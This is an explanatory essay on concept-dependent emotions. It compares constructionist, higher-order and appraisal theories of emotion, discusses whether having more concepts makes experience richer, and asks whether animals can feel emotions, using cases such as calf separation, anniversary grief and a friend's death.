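# Concept-dependent emotions and the richness of experience

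## What it means for an emotion to depend on concepts

A concept-dependent emotion is one that a mind cannot have without certain concepts. Shame, grief and dread of death are the usual candidates, since they seem to require some idea of oneself, of lasting loss and of one's own death, respectively. Psychologists and philosophers disagree about which emotions, if any, depend on concepts in this way, and about whether a mind with more concepts has a richer emotional life.

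The review *The Welfare of Cattle in Different Housing Systems* reports that when a farmer separates a calf from its mother, the heart rates of both animals rise and both call more within ten minutes, and their levels of the stress hormone cortisol stay high for six to eight hours. *Effect of debonding on stress indicators in cows and calves* reports that cows and calves also spent more time near the barrier between them, most of all when contact was first reduced, and describes this as a likely sign that they were expecting a reunion that did not come.

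A widow may feel grief on the anniversary of her husband's death, even many years later. In *The Time Course of Grief Reactions to Spousal Loss*, Carnelley, Wortman and colleagues studied 768 Americans who had lost a spouse between a few months and 64 years earlier, and found that they still thought about, talked about and felt emotions about the spouse decades later. Dates can trigger these feelings. In *A qualitative analysis of loss-related memories after cancer loss*, half of the participants with a prolonged grief disorder, and 31.3% of those without one, described a time of day or year as a trigger. One participant matched each day on the calendar to an event in the last illness, such as the day the patient went back to his room.

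The cow reacts to an absence that began minutes ago. On the morning of the anniversary, the widow's surroundings may be unchanged, and she can react to its being the ninth of March only because she has some grasp of dates. This difference doesn't settle which of them feels worse. A cow's cortisol level is a poor guide to what she feels once it has fallen, and the widow may also miss her husband in ways that don't depend on the date.

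### Feelings, concepts and appraisals

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) separates the components of an emotion using the example of a hiker who meets a grizzly bear. She takes the bear to be dangerous, her heart races, she feels something unpleasant, her eyes widen, she wants to run, and she can't attend to anything else. Theorists largely agree on these components but disagree about which are essential.

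Unpleasantness and agitation belong to affect, which is feeling good or bad, stirred up or calm, before the feeling counts as any particular emotion. Valence is only the pleasantness or unpleasantness. Lindquist, MacCormack and Shablack (2015), in *The role of language in emotion*, describe affect as a representation of the body's changing internal state and compare it to a barometer that shows whether things are good or bad for an organism.

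In *Emotionless Animals*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch (2024) thinks that affect can occur in a mind that never categorizes it using concepts, even if the most demanding theories of emotion are true. He grants that people find such a state very hard to imagine, because when they try to picture feeling bad without applying any concept, they end up applying the concept of feeling bad. But people cannot imagine echolocation either, and that is no reason to think bats experience nothing.

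A concept is a mental category that lets a mind treat different things as instances of one kind. Researchers disagree about how much this takes. In *Emotions Inside Out*, the philosopher Christine Tappolet adopts a demanding standard that requires a thinker to be able to recombine concepts freely. Someone who can think that the lake is turquoise and that the door is red must also be able to think that the door is turquoise. Pigeons fail a test of this sort. They can tell 40 pecks from 50, and 38 from 47, but not 38 from 40, so they seem to have a rough sense of quantity but no concepts of number. Lindquist and colleagues use a looser notion, on which a concept is a store of remembered instances that includes bodily sensations and settings as well as general knowledge. On Tappolet's standard, an animal may tell many things apart and still have no concepts, while a standard that required only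 reliable sorting would credit far more animals with them.

An emotion concept is a concept of a kind of emotion, such as fear or shame. Different peoples have different emotion concepts. The Ifaluk, who live on a Micronesian atoll, have the word *song* for a feeling that the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes as moralistic admonition without any leaning towards revenge. Emotion concepts are different from the concepts a person needs to grasp what an emotion is about, though the two are easily confused. The widow who grieves because it is the anniversary needs some concept of a year. Whether she also needs the concept of grief is a separate question, and people who agree on the first point may disagree on this one.

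Appraisal, the last of the basic terms, is an evaluation, often automatic, of what a situation means for one's concerns. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychologist Magda Arnold introduced the idea to emotion research in 1960 to explain how emotions arise, given that the same event can cause different emotions in different people. In her account, fear comes from appraising something as bad, not yet present and hard to avoid. Richard Lazarus later added other dimensions, including blame. In his account, guilt comes from appraising an event as contrary to one's goals, a moral transgression and one's own fault.

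A mouse could plausibly make the appraisal behind fear, but the appraisal behind guilt seems to require concepts of wrongdoing and of oneself. This difference is much of the reason for suspecting that only some emotions need concepts. Theorists disagree about whether an appraisal causes an emotion, as many psychologists hold, or constitutes it, as many philosophers hold. Lazarus held that an appraisal is both a cause and a part of the emotion.

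### Three ways an emotion may involve a concept

The claim that guilt requires the concept of wrongdoing is ambiguous, because an emotion can depend on a concept in at least three ways.

The concept of an emotion may be part of the feeling, as the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett holds in her theory of constructed emotion. Birch infers from this theory that a creature with no concept of fear feels no fear. He compares this to wine tasting, where a sommelier's categories change what she tastes as well as how she describes it. Demmerling (2021), in *Gefühle und der begriffliche Raum des menschlichen Lebens*, defends the related but weaker view that emotions do not presuppose language, although the ability to use a language can change their content.

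Alternatively, someone may need the concept to notice what the feeling is about. One person sees a storm coming and is afraid. Another hears the forecast, believes a storm is coming, and is afraid too. That belief requires concepts, and Tappolet calls it the cognitive basis of the fear, but she argues that the fear itself contains no concepts in either case. People plausibly learn what "fearsome" means from being afraid, which they could not do if they needed the concept to feel fear. People also go on fearing a tiny spider that they sincerely judge to be harmless, which suggests that the fear and the judgement represent the spider in different ways. Her arguments concern emotions such as fear, disgust and anger. She finds it plausible that the account extends to emotions such as pride and indignation, but leaves the question open.

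The concept may instead only name a feeling that was already complete, as when a child who has had a knot in the stomach before school every Monday learns to call it anxiety. Lindquist and colleagues attribute this view to common sense and reject it. If the view is right about an emotion, that emotion does not depend on the concept.

One way to tell these apart is to imagine the person losing the concept. If the concept was part of the feeling, the emotion disappears too, and perhaps only affect remains. If it was a name, only the person's reports change. Without the concept of a forecast, the radio listener can no longer fear tomorrow's storm, but she fears the one overhead as much as before. The same fear of a storm can arise in several ways, whereas the widow's grief on the anniversary of her husband's death requires the concept of an anniversary, because nobody can see or hear that exactly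 a year has passed. The first snow may remind her of the winter he died, but not of the date. So an emotion can depend strictly on a concept even if no concept is part of how it feels.

Some emotions, such as jealousy, are hard to classify. According to a summary by the German science news service idw, the philosophers Alexandra Zinck and Albert Newen describe jealousy as fear of losing one's partner combined with a "mini-theory" that includes a concept of oneself, beliefs about particular relationships, social norms and hopes for the future. Jealousy is an emotion in its own right if the mini-theory is part of it, but it may be ordinary fear of a complex kind of loss if the jealous person only uses the mini-theory to recognise what there is to lose.

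### From more concepts to richer experience

These distinctions bear on an argument that many people find natural:

1. Some emotions need concepts: a mind without the concepts cannot have the emotions.
2. More sophisticated minds have more of the concepts in question.
3. So more sophisticated minds can have more kinds of emotion.
4. So the experience of more sophisticated minds is richer.

A report by the research organisation Rethink Priorities discusses a closely related idea while examining how the intensity of feeling may vary between species. It suggests that animals with more diverse and deeper emotions (greater "affective complexity") may have emotional states that others lack, and that these states may widen the gap between their worst and best feelings.

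Step 1 is the most modest, and one clear case would establish it. The cases to examine are shame, which may need a concept of oneself; grief, which may need a concept of permanent loss; and dread of death, which may need a concept of one's own end.

Step 2 raises the question of whether more capable minds distinguish more feelings. Rethink Priorities warns that "cognitive sophistication" covers many mostly independent traits, such as remembering the past, directing one's attention and judging what is fair. A mind could be advanced in several of these, or know a great deal about a subject such as chess, and still have no concept relevant to shame or guilt.

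Whether a new concept changes a feeling or only its description matters for the move to step 3. Even if some emotions need concepts, two gaps remain. First, a concept may be necessary for an emotion but not sufficient, since someone can understand what jealousy is without ever being jealous. Second, a concept may only supply a new occasion for an old emotion. On Tappolet's account, the person who understands forecasts has one more thing to fear but no new kind of fear.

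Birch points out that dogs may have no category for vanilla or lavender and may sort smells by whatever patterns matter to dogs. He thinks the same could be true of their feelings. If so, humans and dogs would have different sets of emotions, and we would need a further argument to show that the human set is larger.

Step 4 depends on whether concepts deepen feelings or only add kinds of feeling, and before that on what "richer" means.

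### Four senses of "rich"

In *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness* (2020), Birch, Schnell and Clayton argued that no single scale could rank species as more or less conscious, and proposed five dimensions instead. One was evaluative richness, the richness of an animal's experiences of valence. They noted that it has several components, and that an animal might rate high on one and low on another. Birch distinguished four components in his 2024 paper.

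Categorization power is how finely a mind sorts its experiences into kinds, where the sorting is part of the experience itself. Some people can say that they feel bad or tired but struggle to say more, while others can tell at once whether they are anxious, depressed, weary or jaded. A creature that couldn't classify its feelings at all would have no categorization power.

Acuity is the smallest difference a mind can notice. A person may be sure that a smell has just changed without being able to identify it. Similarly, an animal with no emotion concepts might notice that it now feels slightly worse. Some experiments come close to measuring this. Researchers offered rats a sugar solution that they could reach only by entering a cold chamber, and the rats put up with lower temperatures for sweeter solutions. The rats weighed sweetness against cold, and testing smaller and smaller changes in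 either would show how finely they do so. Birch and colleagues write that no one had yet compared species on such trade-offs, and that it remains open how sophisticated the trade-offs must be before they indicate conscious feeling.

Bandwidth, one of the four senses of richness, is how many pleasant or unpleasant states a mind can feel at once. A runner near the limit of endurance can feel the pain of the effort and also pleasure at bearing it. Birch thinks complex emotions depend on the capacity to process several such states together. But bandwidth need not depend on complex emotions, so an animal without human concepts might still have plenty of it.

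Maximum intensity is how strong a feeling can get. If acuity is the spacing of the marks on a ruler, maximum intensity is the ruler's length. Some animals may feel a grave injury as mildly as a heavily sedated person would, and others may feel pleasures and pains far beyond the human range, but researchers have no agreed way to find out whether either is true.

An invented example shows how much the four can differ. Suppose feelings range from −100 (the worst possible) to +100 (the best). One mind sorts its feelings only into good and bad, but it ranges from −90 to +90 and notices changes of a single point. Another recognises thirty kinds of emotion, but it ranges from −20 to +20 and notices only changes of five points or more. The first has two categories and 181 distinguishable levels of feeling, while the second has thirty categories and nine levels. The second mind can have more kinds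 of feeling because it also sorts by circumstance, such as whether a mildly unpleasant feeling follows an insult or its own mistake. Which mind has the richer experience depends on which sense of "richer" is meant.

Real animals show this kind of split in perception. Birch suggests that humans may well be better than falcons at sorting what they see into categories, even though falcons have sharper vision. The evidence for a similar split in feelings is much thinner, and the framework is more a way to pose questions than to measure anything. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems*, a later review, uses the 2020 paper's five dimensions to organise findings about animals but does not treat them as a validated scale.

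If "richer" means greater categorization power, step 4 follows almost by definition, at least where the extra emotions differ in how they feel. In any of the other senses, it needs separate evidence. Birch leaves open whether feelings not shaped by concepts are more intense than emotions, less intense, or about the same, or whether there is no systematic relation. He adds that maximum intensity is arguably the sense that matters most to a classical utilitarian, who judges actions by the pleasure and suffering they cause, and it is also the hardest of the four to study.

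## The view that concepts make the emotion

According to the constructionist view, people form an emotion by applying an emotion concept to signals from the body and the situation. If so, fear depends on concepts as much as shame does, and the first step of the argument that having more concepts makes experience richer is true of every emotion.

The best-known constructionist theory is Barrett's theory of constructed emotion, which has changed since she published its first version in 2006. She originally held that the mind starts with affect and turns it into an emotion by categorizing it. For example, someone who feels bad and agitated becomes afraid by applying the concept of fear. In *Constructionist Approaches to Emotion in Psychology and Related Fields*, Barrett and Lida abandon this view. They hold that pleasantness and agitation are features the brain computes while it interprets its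 signals, so no complete bad feeling exists before the brain applies a concept. In *Categorization is 'baked' into the brain*, Barrett and Miller (2026) apply a similar idea to perception in general, arguing that the brain categorizes from the beginning rather than detecting features first and categorizing last, as scientists have traditionally assumed.

### One episode of fear

In an example from Quanta Magazine's *A New Framework for How the Brain Compresses Our Noisy World* (2026), a woman walking down a dark alley hears a quick, rhythmic patter and takes it for a stranger's footsteps. On an open street on a clear day, she would take the same sound for a pigeon taking flight. Barrett and Lida explain her fear in the alley roughly as follows.

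The episode begins before she hears the sound. Her brain manages her body's energy more efficiently by preparing for needs than by waiting for them. So it constantly reassembles pieces of past occasions that resemble the present one, such as other walks at night or a time when someone followed her. These occasions may have little in common physically, and may be alike only in that each involved a threat or the goal of getting away.

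The reassembled pieces are predictions about what she may have to do, what her body will need for it, and what she will then see, hear and feel. *Cultivating Emotional Granularity* treats "concepts" as another name for these predictions. Her brain therefore applies the concept of fear by preparing for the alley as it prepared for earlier occasions of fear, which is different from thinking "this is fear".

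When the signals arrive, her brain has to infer their causes. The patter could have several, and so could her quickened heartbeat, which might come from climbing a hill. Her brain compares the signals with its predictions and selects the predictions that fit best. If a pigeon then flaps past her head, the predictions were wrong, and her brain can correct them.

If the predictions of a threat fit best, they give the signals their meaning. She hears the patter as footsteps, and her pounding heart becomes part of being afraid. By now her brain has begun preparing her heart and legs for a faster pace, and it has also predicted how the movement will feel. On Barrett and Lida's account, this preparation comes first and gives rise to the experience, whereas people usually suppose that the woman hears a threat, feels afraid and then hurries. Barrett and Lida also reject the causal role that many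 psychologists give to appraisals. On their view, the alley's threatening appearance is part of what her experience is like and doesn't explain how the experience arose.

A person's next episode of fear may look quite different from the last. Barrett and Lida say that an angry person may scowl, cry, freeze or laugh, depending on what served similar goals in the past, and may find the anger pleasant or unpleasant. They deny that any physical change, even the firing of a particular group of neurons, has an emotional meaning of its own. Frye and Lindquist see a forerunner of this idea in the psychologist William Hunt, who wrote in 1941 that the only thing common to every case of an emotion was the word people used to report it.

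### Why there is no fear without the concept

Suppose the woman had no concept of fear. Her heart might still pound, she might run, and she might feel bad. But on Barrett's theory none of this would be fear, because all of it could also occur in anger or in a race. Her actual state was fear only because her brain grouped it with past instances of fear.

In *Basic Emotions or Constructed Emotions*, van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger (2023) tried to reconcile Barrett's theory with the view that people inherit a few basic emotions, proposing that the two approaches address different questions. In a later reply, *Beyond Right and Wrong*, van Heijst, Ploeger and Kret (2025) defined an emotion as a bodily response to an external event that promotes survival, and a feeling as the mental representation of the resulting bodily changes. Basic-emotion theories would then be mainly about emotions, and Barrett's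 theory mainly about feelings. On these definitions, someone without the concept of fear could have the emotion without the feeling.

Barrett, Atzil and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Constructed Emotion*, reject this division. They argue that it misrepresents their theory, and that the two approaches can't be reconciled because their assumptions are incommensurate and they have to be evaluated by different methods. The dispute matters less for the question of whether concepts enrich experience, because that question is about feelings, which van Heijst and her colleagues leave to Barrett's theory.

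If people who lack a concept also lack the emotion, then people with finer concepts should have different feelings. People vary in emotional granularity, which is how finely they distinguish emotions of the same valence. Barrett calls those who distinguish them very finely "sommeliers of emotion". Birch explains that training gives a wine sommelier much more specific expectations than a novice has. She compares these expectations with what is in the glass, so her categories can change the taste itself.

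Emotion concepts should have the same effect if they too are predictions. Someone whose brain can predict dread, nervousness or embarrassment should feel something different from someone whose brain can predict only a general bad feeling. *Cultivating Emotional Granularity* contrasts this view with models in which people make these distinctions after the emotion has emerged.

The wine comparison helps explain the theory but is weak evidence for it. A basic-emotion theorist can reply that both people feel the same blend of emotions and one is better at identifying its parts, as some diners are better at identifying the spices in a dish. Birch counts emotional granularity among the most persuasive evidence for constructionism, but he thinks basic-emotion theorists can explain it in this way. Experiments that manipulate people's access to emotion words may better distinguish the two explanations.

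### LeDoux and Brown's theory

LeDoux and Brown (2017), in *A higher-order theory of emotional consciousness*, agree with Barrett that fear depends on interpretation, but they disagree with her about what the brain interprets. They distinguish the feeling of fear from "defensive survival circuits", which detect threats and control responses such as freezing and a racing heart. One such circuit centres on the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain. Humans share such circuits with other animals, and LeDoux and Brown hold that the circuits operate unconsciously.

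Evidence for this view comes largely from cases in which bodily responses to threats and reported fear do not occur together. When experimenters show people a threatening image in a way that keeps them from noticing it, the amygdala becomes active and the body reacts, but people report no fear, even when told to examine their feelings. People with blindsight, who cannot consciously see part of their visual field because of brain damage, show a similar pattern when a threat appears there. People with amygdala damage can still feel afraid, even though the damage disrupts their bodily responses to threats.

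These findings make it hard to equate fear with activity in the amygdala. They are weaker evidence that the people who reported no fear felt nothing. The philosopher Ned Block thinks people can have experiences without having cognitive access to them, so someone who agrees with him could say that these people had a feeling they couldn't report. LeDoux and Brown, unlike their opponents, find it hard to imagine an experience that the person having it is unaware of.

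LeDoux and Brown start from higher-order theories of consciousness, on which a mental state is conscious only if the mind also represents that state. Suppose a woman has a snake at her feet. Her visual cortex represents the snake, and her memory adds facts about snakes, including that they can hurt people. All this is still unconscious. When her brain then represents this combined information, she becomes aware that a dangerous situation is unfolding.

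According to LeDoux and Brown, this is not yet fear, because her brain does not yet represent her. To do so, it must also draw on her self-schema, her autobiographical memories about who she is and how she tends to think, act and feel. She is then aware that she herself is in danger. Even that is not enough, since someone can be aware that she herself is looking at a pencil and feel no emotion. Typically, her survival circuits add what is missing by arousing her brain and body and drawing her attention to the snake. These changes match her fear schema, her stored knowledge of harmful things and of how people react to them, and the schema shapes the resulting experience.

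A fear schema is close to what this report calls an emotion concept. People learn such schemas in childhood, and LeDoux and Brown think feelings become more differentiated with experience, so that fright becomes distinct from startle, panic, dread and anxiety. LeDoux states the general idea more bluntly in the Association for Psychological Science's *Redefining Fear*, where he calls fear "a cognitive event, not an innate feeling inherited from animal ancestors".

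Barrett thinks LeDoux's approach keeps too much of the older view. According to *Going Native. Emotion Science in the Twenty-First Century*, she argues that anyone who proposes basic survival states and then links them to feelings is still assuming that basic emotional states exist. On her theory, no such state underlies fear, so fear cannot be a higher-order description of one.

The theories also differ about the self. LeDoux and Brown write "no self, no emotion", and they apply this to joy and love as well as fear. In their view, a stranger's suffering moves people only because they imagine themselves in the stranger's place, and fear requires a representation of oneself just as shame does. Barrett's theory instead requires a category abstract enough to group very different occasions. A creature with a rich sense of its own past but only crude categories would not meet this requirement,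 while LeDoux and Brown would deny fear to a creature that grouped threats abstractly but never represented them as threats to itself.

Requiring a self in this sense has consequences that many people will find hard to accept. Newborns have almost no autobiographical memories, so it would seem to follow that they are never afraid. LeDoux and Brown themselves conclude that nobody can be mistaken about which emotion they are feeling, because the emotion is the experience as the person interprets it. If a man sincerely believes he is angry and a friend tells him he is really jealous, the friend may be right that jealousy would make sense of his behaviour but, on their view, is wrong about what he feels.

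### More kinds of emotion, but not necessarily stronger ones

Both theories predict that a mind can feel more kinds of emotion as it gains emotion concepts and applies them to its own states. They therefore support the step from more concepts to more kinds of emotion only when the new concepts are emotion concepts. Gaining the concept of a forecast or an anniversary would not be enough.

New kinds of feeling may partly replace old ones as well as add to the repertoire. Constructionists compare emotion concepts to cookie cutters, which can divide the same dough in many ways. As Birch puts it, one person's depression could be another's anxiety, or a third person's feeling bad without knowing why. Someone who learns the concepts of weariness and disappointment may less often feel merely bad.

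Counting words is also a poor way to measure an emotional repertoire. English has more than three dozen words for experiences related to fear, according to LeDoux and Brown. But Barrett and Lida hold that the brain builds each category anew for each situation, so two episodes described by the same word may feel quite different.

Comparisons between languages have not settled whether the prediction is true. Danish has the word *hygge* for the cosiness of eating or drinking with friends or family, but a basic-emotion theorist can treat such feelings as combinations of basic ones. Translators can find words for "anger" and "fear" in more than two thousand languages, but constructionists can reply that people everywhere face threats and so have reason to develop similar concepts. Birch concludes that this evidence favours neither side, and that Barrett's theory does not yet have compelling support.

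On this view, people with more emotion concepts can have more kinds of emotion, but their feelings need not be stronger, just as a sommelier who distinguishes more notes in a wine need not taste it more strongly. On Barrett's theory, applying the concept of anger doesn't even determine whether the feeling is pleasant or unpleasant.

LeDoux and Brown give some reason to think that much of an emotion's strength comes from something other than concepts. They predict that damage to survival circuits, or to circuits that sense the body, should weaken fear without eliminating it. They also interpret studies of patients with autonomic failure, whose nervous systems no longer regulate the body normally, as showing that mainly the amount of feeling changes. If that is right, concepts may largely determine which emotion someone has, while the body has more influence on its strength. The evidence is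 thin, though, and LeDoux and Brown say nobody knows whether fear without the amygdala's contribution differs from ordinary fear in strength or in quality.

### Whether other animals have emotions

A theory on which fear requires a concept raises the question of whether animals can feel fear. Barrett does not hold that emotion concepts require language, so the fact that mice can't talk doesn't settle the question. For Birch, the difficulty is how abstract the concepts are. A person may flee from a bear, hesitate before walking onto a comedy stage, freeze at an email about a job application, or keep refreshing a news page because a friend may be caught up in a disaster. All of these can be fear, but the sights, sounds and movements involved have almost nothing in common.

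On Barrett's theory, as Birch reads it, instances of fear belong together because of their significance in people's social lives. Each involves a perceived threat, high arousal and unpleasantness, and normally motivates vigilance or escape, where "normally" refers partly to a community's norms about how to respond. Birch compares the concept of fear to the concept of money, which covers coins, paper notes, plastic cards and numbers on a screen. Children learn to group these things together because adults call them all "money", and it is hard to see how they would learn to otherwise.

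Birch's challenge can be set out in four steps:

1. An animal feels fear only if it has the concept of fear.
2. To have that concept, it must grasp an abstract pattern that involves norms about appropriate responses.
3. Other animals probably cannot grasp patterns of this kind.
4. So other animals probably never feel fear, and the same reasoning applies to other emotions.

One response is to deny step 3. The constructionist Eliza Bliss-Moreau has suggested that macaques and corvids (the crow family) deserve further study. Even bees can pass tests that, in humans, require recognizing whether two things are the same or different. But judging that two things are the same is much simpler than judging that a response is appropriate, and Birch doubts that even the other great apes can make the second kind of judgement. He also finds it implausible that animals need such abilities to have emotions.

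Barrett largely accepts step 3, and replies that an animal's fear can still be real for the humans who observe it, though not necessarily for the animal. In the Irish Examiner's *Do animals have emotions or are we merely projecting our own?*, a reprint of one of her essays, she describes a fly that rubs its legs together under a swatter, a rat that freezes at a tone it associates with a shock, and a man who keeps looking back at a stranger following him down a dark street. The three have different brains and bodies and are doing different things. A scientist may say that all of them are afraid, but Barrett thinks the similarity is in the scientist's brain. She compares this to the category of planets, which includes both a small, hot rock and a gigantic ball of gas.

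Birch objects with the case of a laboratory mouse that startles in front of a video camera. Years later a scientist watches the footage and judges that the mouse was afraid. On Barrett's view, this judgement makes it true that the mouse was afraid from the scientist's perspective, and if nobody had watched the footage, it would not have been true. Yet the mouse would have felt and done the same things either way. Birch concludes that the scientist's judgement attributes fear to the mouse without making the mouse afraid, and that the mouse's emotions must depend on its own concepts.

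The comparison with planets doesn't help Barrett here. Astronomers can classify Jupiter however they find useful, because Jupiter has no experiences. People who ask whether a mouse is afraid usually want to know what the mouse feels, and a human classification cannot settle that. Barrett's view leaves room for animals to have an inner life, but it doesn't give the mouse any fear of its own. She suggests that animals may feel things that humans cannot, and that an elephant standing by a dead elephant for days may be guarding the body, gloating over a rival or experiencing something beyond human comprehension.

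### Emotion concepts that work like smell concepts

Birch prefers to reject step 2. He keeps the idea that concepts shape emotions from the start, but holds that the instances of an emotion share more than an abstract, social pattern. He calls this grounded constructionism, in contrast to Barrett's abstract version. On his view, episodes of fear also share patterns of activity in the nervous system, which a creature can detect from the inside.

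Smell is closer to what Birch has in mind than colour, which is too simple a model. Human eyes have receptors that play a specific role in seeing red, but nobody has a fear receptor. Molecules with very different structures can smell alike, and very similar ones can smell different, so the common element in a smell is hard to identify from outside. It may be a list of alternative blends of molecules. Even so, stimuli that smell of citrus do have something in common, or perfumery would be impossible. Concepts still matter, because a trained perfumer smells things differently from a novice.

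Fear might be like citrus in these respects. Several circuits could each give rise to it, perhaps including some of the inherited ones that the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp proposed, and the concept of fear would pick out a real pattern among them. The nervous system would contain many such overlapping patterns, and a creature would have concepts for only a few. To have emotions, an animal would then only need to sort signals from its own body, much as it already sorts colours and smells, and would not need to grasp social norms. Some animals might sort these signals better than humans do. Their categories need not match human ones, so Birch still warns against inferring human-like emotions from an animal's behaviour.

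The proposal's weak point is that nobody has identified the patterns. Birch concedes this, and says that lists of alternatives would be hard to find with methods such as brain imaging. But allowing such lists also makes his proposal hard to test. Any collection of bodily states fits some list of alternatives, so if the list can be any length, grounded constructionism becomes difficult to distinguish from Barrett's version. Grounded constructionism would gain support if an animal that had learned to press a lever in one frightening situation also pressed it in others that outwardly had nothing in common with the first.

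Barrett might reject the comparison with smell as well. Barrett and Lida classify scents as abstract categories because different chemicals can produce the same smell by binding to the same receptors. Birch agrees that they can, so part of the disagreement is about the word "abstract". Barrett and Lida use it for categories whose members differ physically but serve the same function, while Birch uses it for those whose members have no sensory pattern in common.

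Barrett and Lida hold that every animal's brain forms categories, and that the expanded association areas of the human cortex may allow for more abstract ones. By their standard, a dog that recognises a scent already has an abstract category, so whether dogs can feel fear depends on how much abstraction fear requires. Barrett judges that only humans can reach the level required for emotions. This is an estimate of what different brains can do, and better evidence about animals could overturn it without refuting the rest of her theory.

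### Feeling bad without an emotion concept

Both versions of constructionism allow an animal to have pleasant and unpleasant experiences without any emotion concepts. In an essay in the Irish Examiner, Barrett distinguishes emotion from mood (roughly what this report calls affect), which she describes as present even when a person is not emotional. She thinks nobody can be sure whether other animals consciously feel mood, but she mentions behaviour that suggests they might. Injured chickens choose feed that contains painkillers over regular feed, and some fish will enter shallow water, where predators may be, to reach opioids.

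Research on people offers some indirect support for separating valence from the rest of an emotion. According to the Association for Psychological Science, LeDoux and Michael Gazzaniga found in split-brain experiments in the 1970s that people could rate how positive or negative a stimulus was without being able to identify it. This suggests that the brain can evaluate something without making its identity available for report. But the participants had ordinary human emotion concepts, so the experiments can't show what a mind without such concepts would feel.

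Viola (2017), in *Constructing nonhuman animal emotion*, suspects that the attempt to extend constructionism to animals is poorly founded. One of his doubts, according to Birch, is whether valence is any less constructed than emotion, or any safer to attribute to other species. Barrett and Lida's revised account gives this doubt some support, because they now treat valence as something the brain computes while categorizing. On that account, a mouse may need categories of some kind to feel bad. But it would not need the category of fear, and Barrett and Lida think all animals have some ability to categorize.

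Birch accepts that a demanding theory of consciousness might rule out valenced experience in many animals, even if Barrett's theory does not. He sees no reason to think that an animal's suffering matters less morally because no emotion concept applies to it. But such suffering may be harder to relieve, because a keeper who knows only that an animal feels bad cannot tell whether to treat it for fear, boredom or pain.

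## The view that concepts let emotions respond to more

Appraisal theorists think people can be afraid without having the concept of fear. On their view, emotions depend on how people evaluate what happens to them, and concepts matter because they let people evaluate more things. For example, someone who understands contracts can be furious about a clause that wouldn't bother someone who doesn't understand them.

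Evaluations also depend on goals. A cancelled flight annoys a passenger on her way to a wedding and relieves one who was dreading the trip. Lazarus built his theory around such differences, and held that emotion always depends on cognition. The psychologist Robert Zajonc held that emotion comes first and is independent of cognition. Leventhal and Scherer described this dispute as largely about definitions in *The Relationship of Emotion to Cognition* (1987), and the psychologist Phoebe Ellsworth agrees in *Levels of Thought and Levels of Emotion* (1994). Nearly every emotion involves cognition if processing a sound counts, but many emotions start without it if only conscious reasoning does. Ellsworth doubts that all emotions share some minimum of cognition.

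### Scherer's checks

Leventhal and Scherer proposed that people continually check five things about an event:

- Novelty: has something changed?
- Pleasantness: is it pleasant or unpleasant in itself?
- Relevance to goals: does it help or hinder what the person wants?
- Ability to cope: can she change the situation, or adjust to it?
- Fit with standards: does it agree with social norms and her own values?

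Grandjean, Sander and Scherer (2008) describe a later version of the model in *Conscious emotional experience emerges as a function of multilevel, appraisal-driven response synchronization*. The checks run in sequence, and each result changes the body and the person's attention before the next check finishes. The emotion is the whole episode, including the bodily changes, the facial expression, the urge to act and the feeling.

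Novelty and pleasantness are the easiest to check without concepts. A bang can startle a newborn, and Ellsworth points out that appraisal theory doesn't require anyone to recognise an object before liking or disliking it. She treats four other appraisals as progressively more complex: the sense of an obstacle, of control, of who caused the event and of whether it was legitimate. But animals seem to manage some of these too. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, in *Upheavals of Thought* (2001), cites Martin Seligman's research on helplessness, which suggests that an animal can become depressed, and even die, if it finds that nothing it does makes a difference. This looks like a check on coping made without words.

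Leventhal and Scherer distinguish three levels at which people process events. The sensory-motor level uses mechanisms that are mostly inherited to match events against simple templates. The schematic level uses learned patterns, often acquired from others, and usually works automatically and unconsciously. The conceptual level requires consciousness and draws on cultural meanings. The same check, such as whether something is unpleasant, can run at more than one level. A bitter taste is unpleasant at the sensory-motor level, the smell of a hospital may be unpleasant at the schematic level to someone who was once ill there, and a letter about a shrinking pension is unpleasant only to someone who understands it.

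So whether a check needs concepts depends on the level at which it runs. The check for fit with standards is the hardest to imagine without concepts. A toddler whose parents have often scolded her for reaching towards the stove may hesitate the next time, but she may only be expecting another scolding, with no idea that she is breaking a rule.

The levels can also conflict. People scream at horror films while knowing that nobody is in danger. Ellsworth's explanation is that running from an imaginary threat wastes a little time, but waiting to make sure that a threat is real can be fatal. So the emotion starts early, and the knowledge that the monster is a special effect only modifies it afterwards. Young children, who are less affected by that knowledge, shout warnings to the characters and sometimes try to run out of the cinema.

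A new concept may only give a person another way to reach a familiar answer to these checks. Someone who understands forecasts, for example, can come to fear a storm by reading one. Other concepts may make new answers possible, such as "this was my fault", and only these could add to the kinds of emotion a person can have.

### A friend's death

Ruth and Dan play cards every Thursday. Dan dies while visiting his daughter, and nobody tells Ruth. On Thursday his chair is empty, and she misses him and feels sad. She appraises his death only as an absence, and she thinks she can do something about it, such as phone him or wait until next week.

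A dog could probably feel this much. Nussbaum describes two dogs, Lupa and Remus, who lived with the philosopher George Pitcher and another man and were dejected whenever the men were away.

Then Dan's daughter calls to tell Ruth that he has died. The chair looks the same, but Ruth now understands that he will never sit in it again, and her sadness becomes grief. A week later she remembers that Dan had mentioned a pain in his chest, and that she had told him it was indigestion. She starts to think that his death was partly her fault, and she feels guilty.

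| Check | Dan is absent | Dan is gone for good | Ruth is partly to blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | unexpected | unexpected | unexpected |
| Pleasantness | unpleasant | unpleasant | unpleasant |
| Goals | hindered | hindered | hindered |
| Coping | can change it | cannot change it | cannot change it |
| Standards | not at issue | not at issue | violated |
| Emotion | sadness | grief | guilt, alongside grief |

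Each step changes one answer, and the concept of a permanent loss changes the one about coping. That concept may also make Ruth feel much worse, and the table can't show whether her grief is a new kind of emotion or a more intense sadness. Whether grief always needs this concept is a separate question.

To feel guilt, Ruth must also think that she could have acted differently, that a friend ought to have done so, and that she is the person who gave the bad advice. Nussbaum stresses the last thought, because a guilty person has to identify a past wrongdoer with her present self. Ruth still feels grief, so in this case a new thought gives her an additional emotion.

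Phil Hutchinson describes a case in *Shame and Cognitivism* that complicates this step. A careful, sober driver hits and kills a boy who has darted into the road on his bicycle. The policeman tells the driver it wasn't his fault. Years later, the driver still feels shame whenever a child looks at him. He searches for a belief that would explain the shame and dismisses each one he finds. Hutchinson thinks the shame makes sense anyway.

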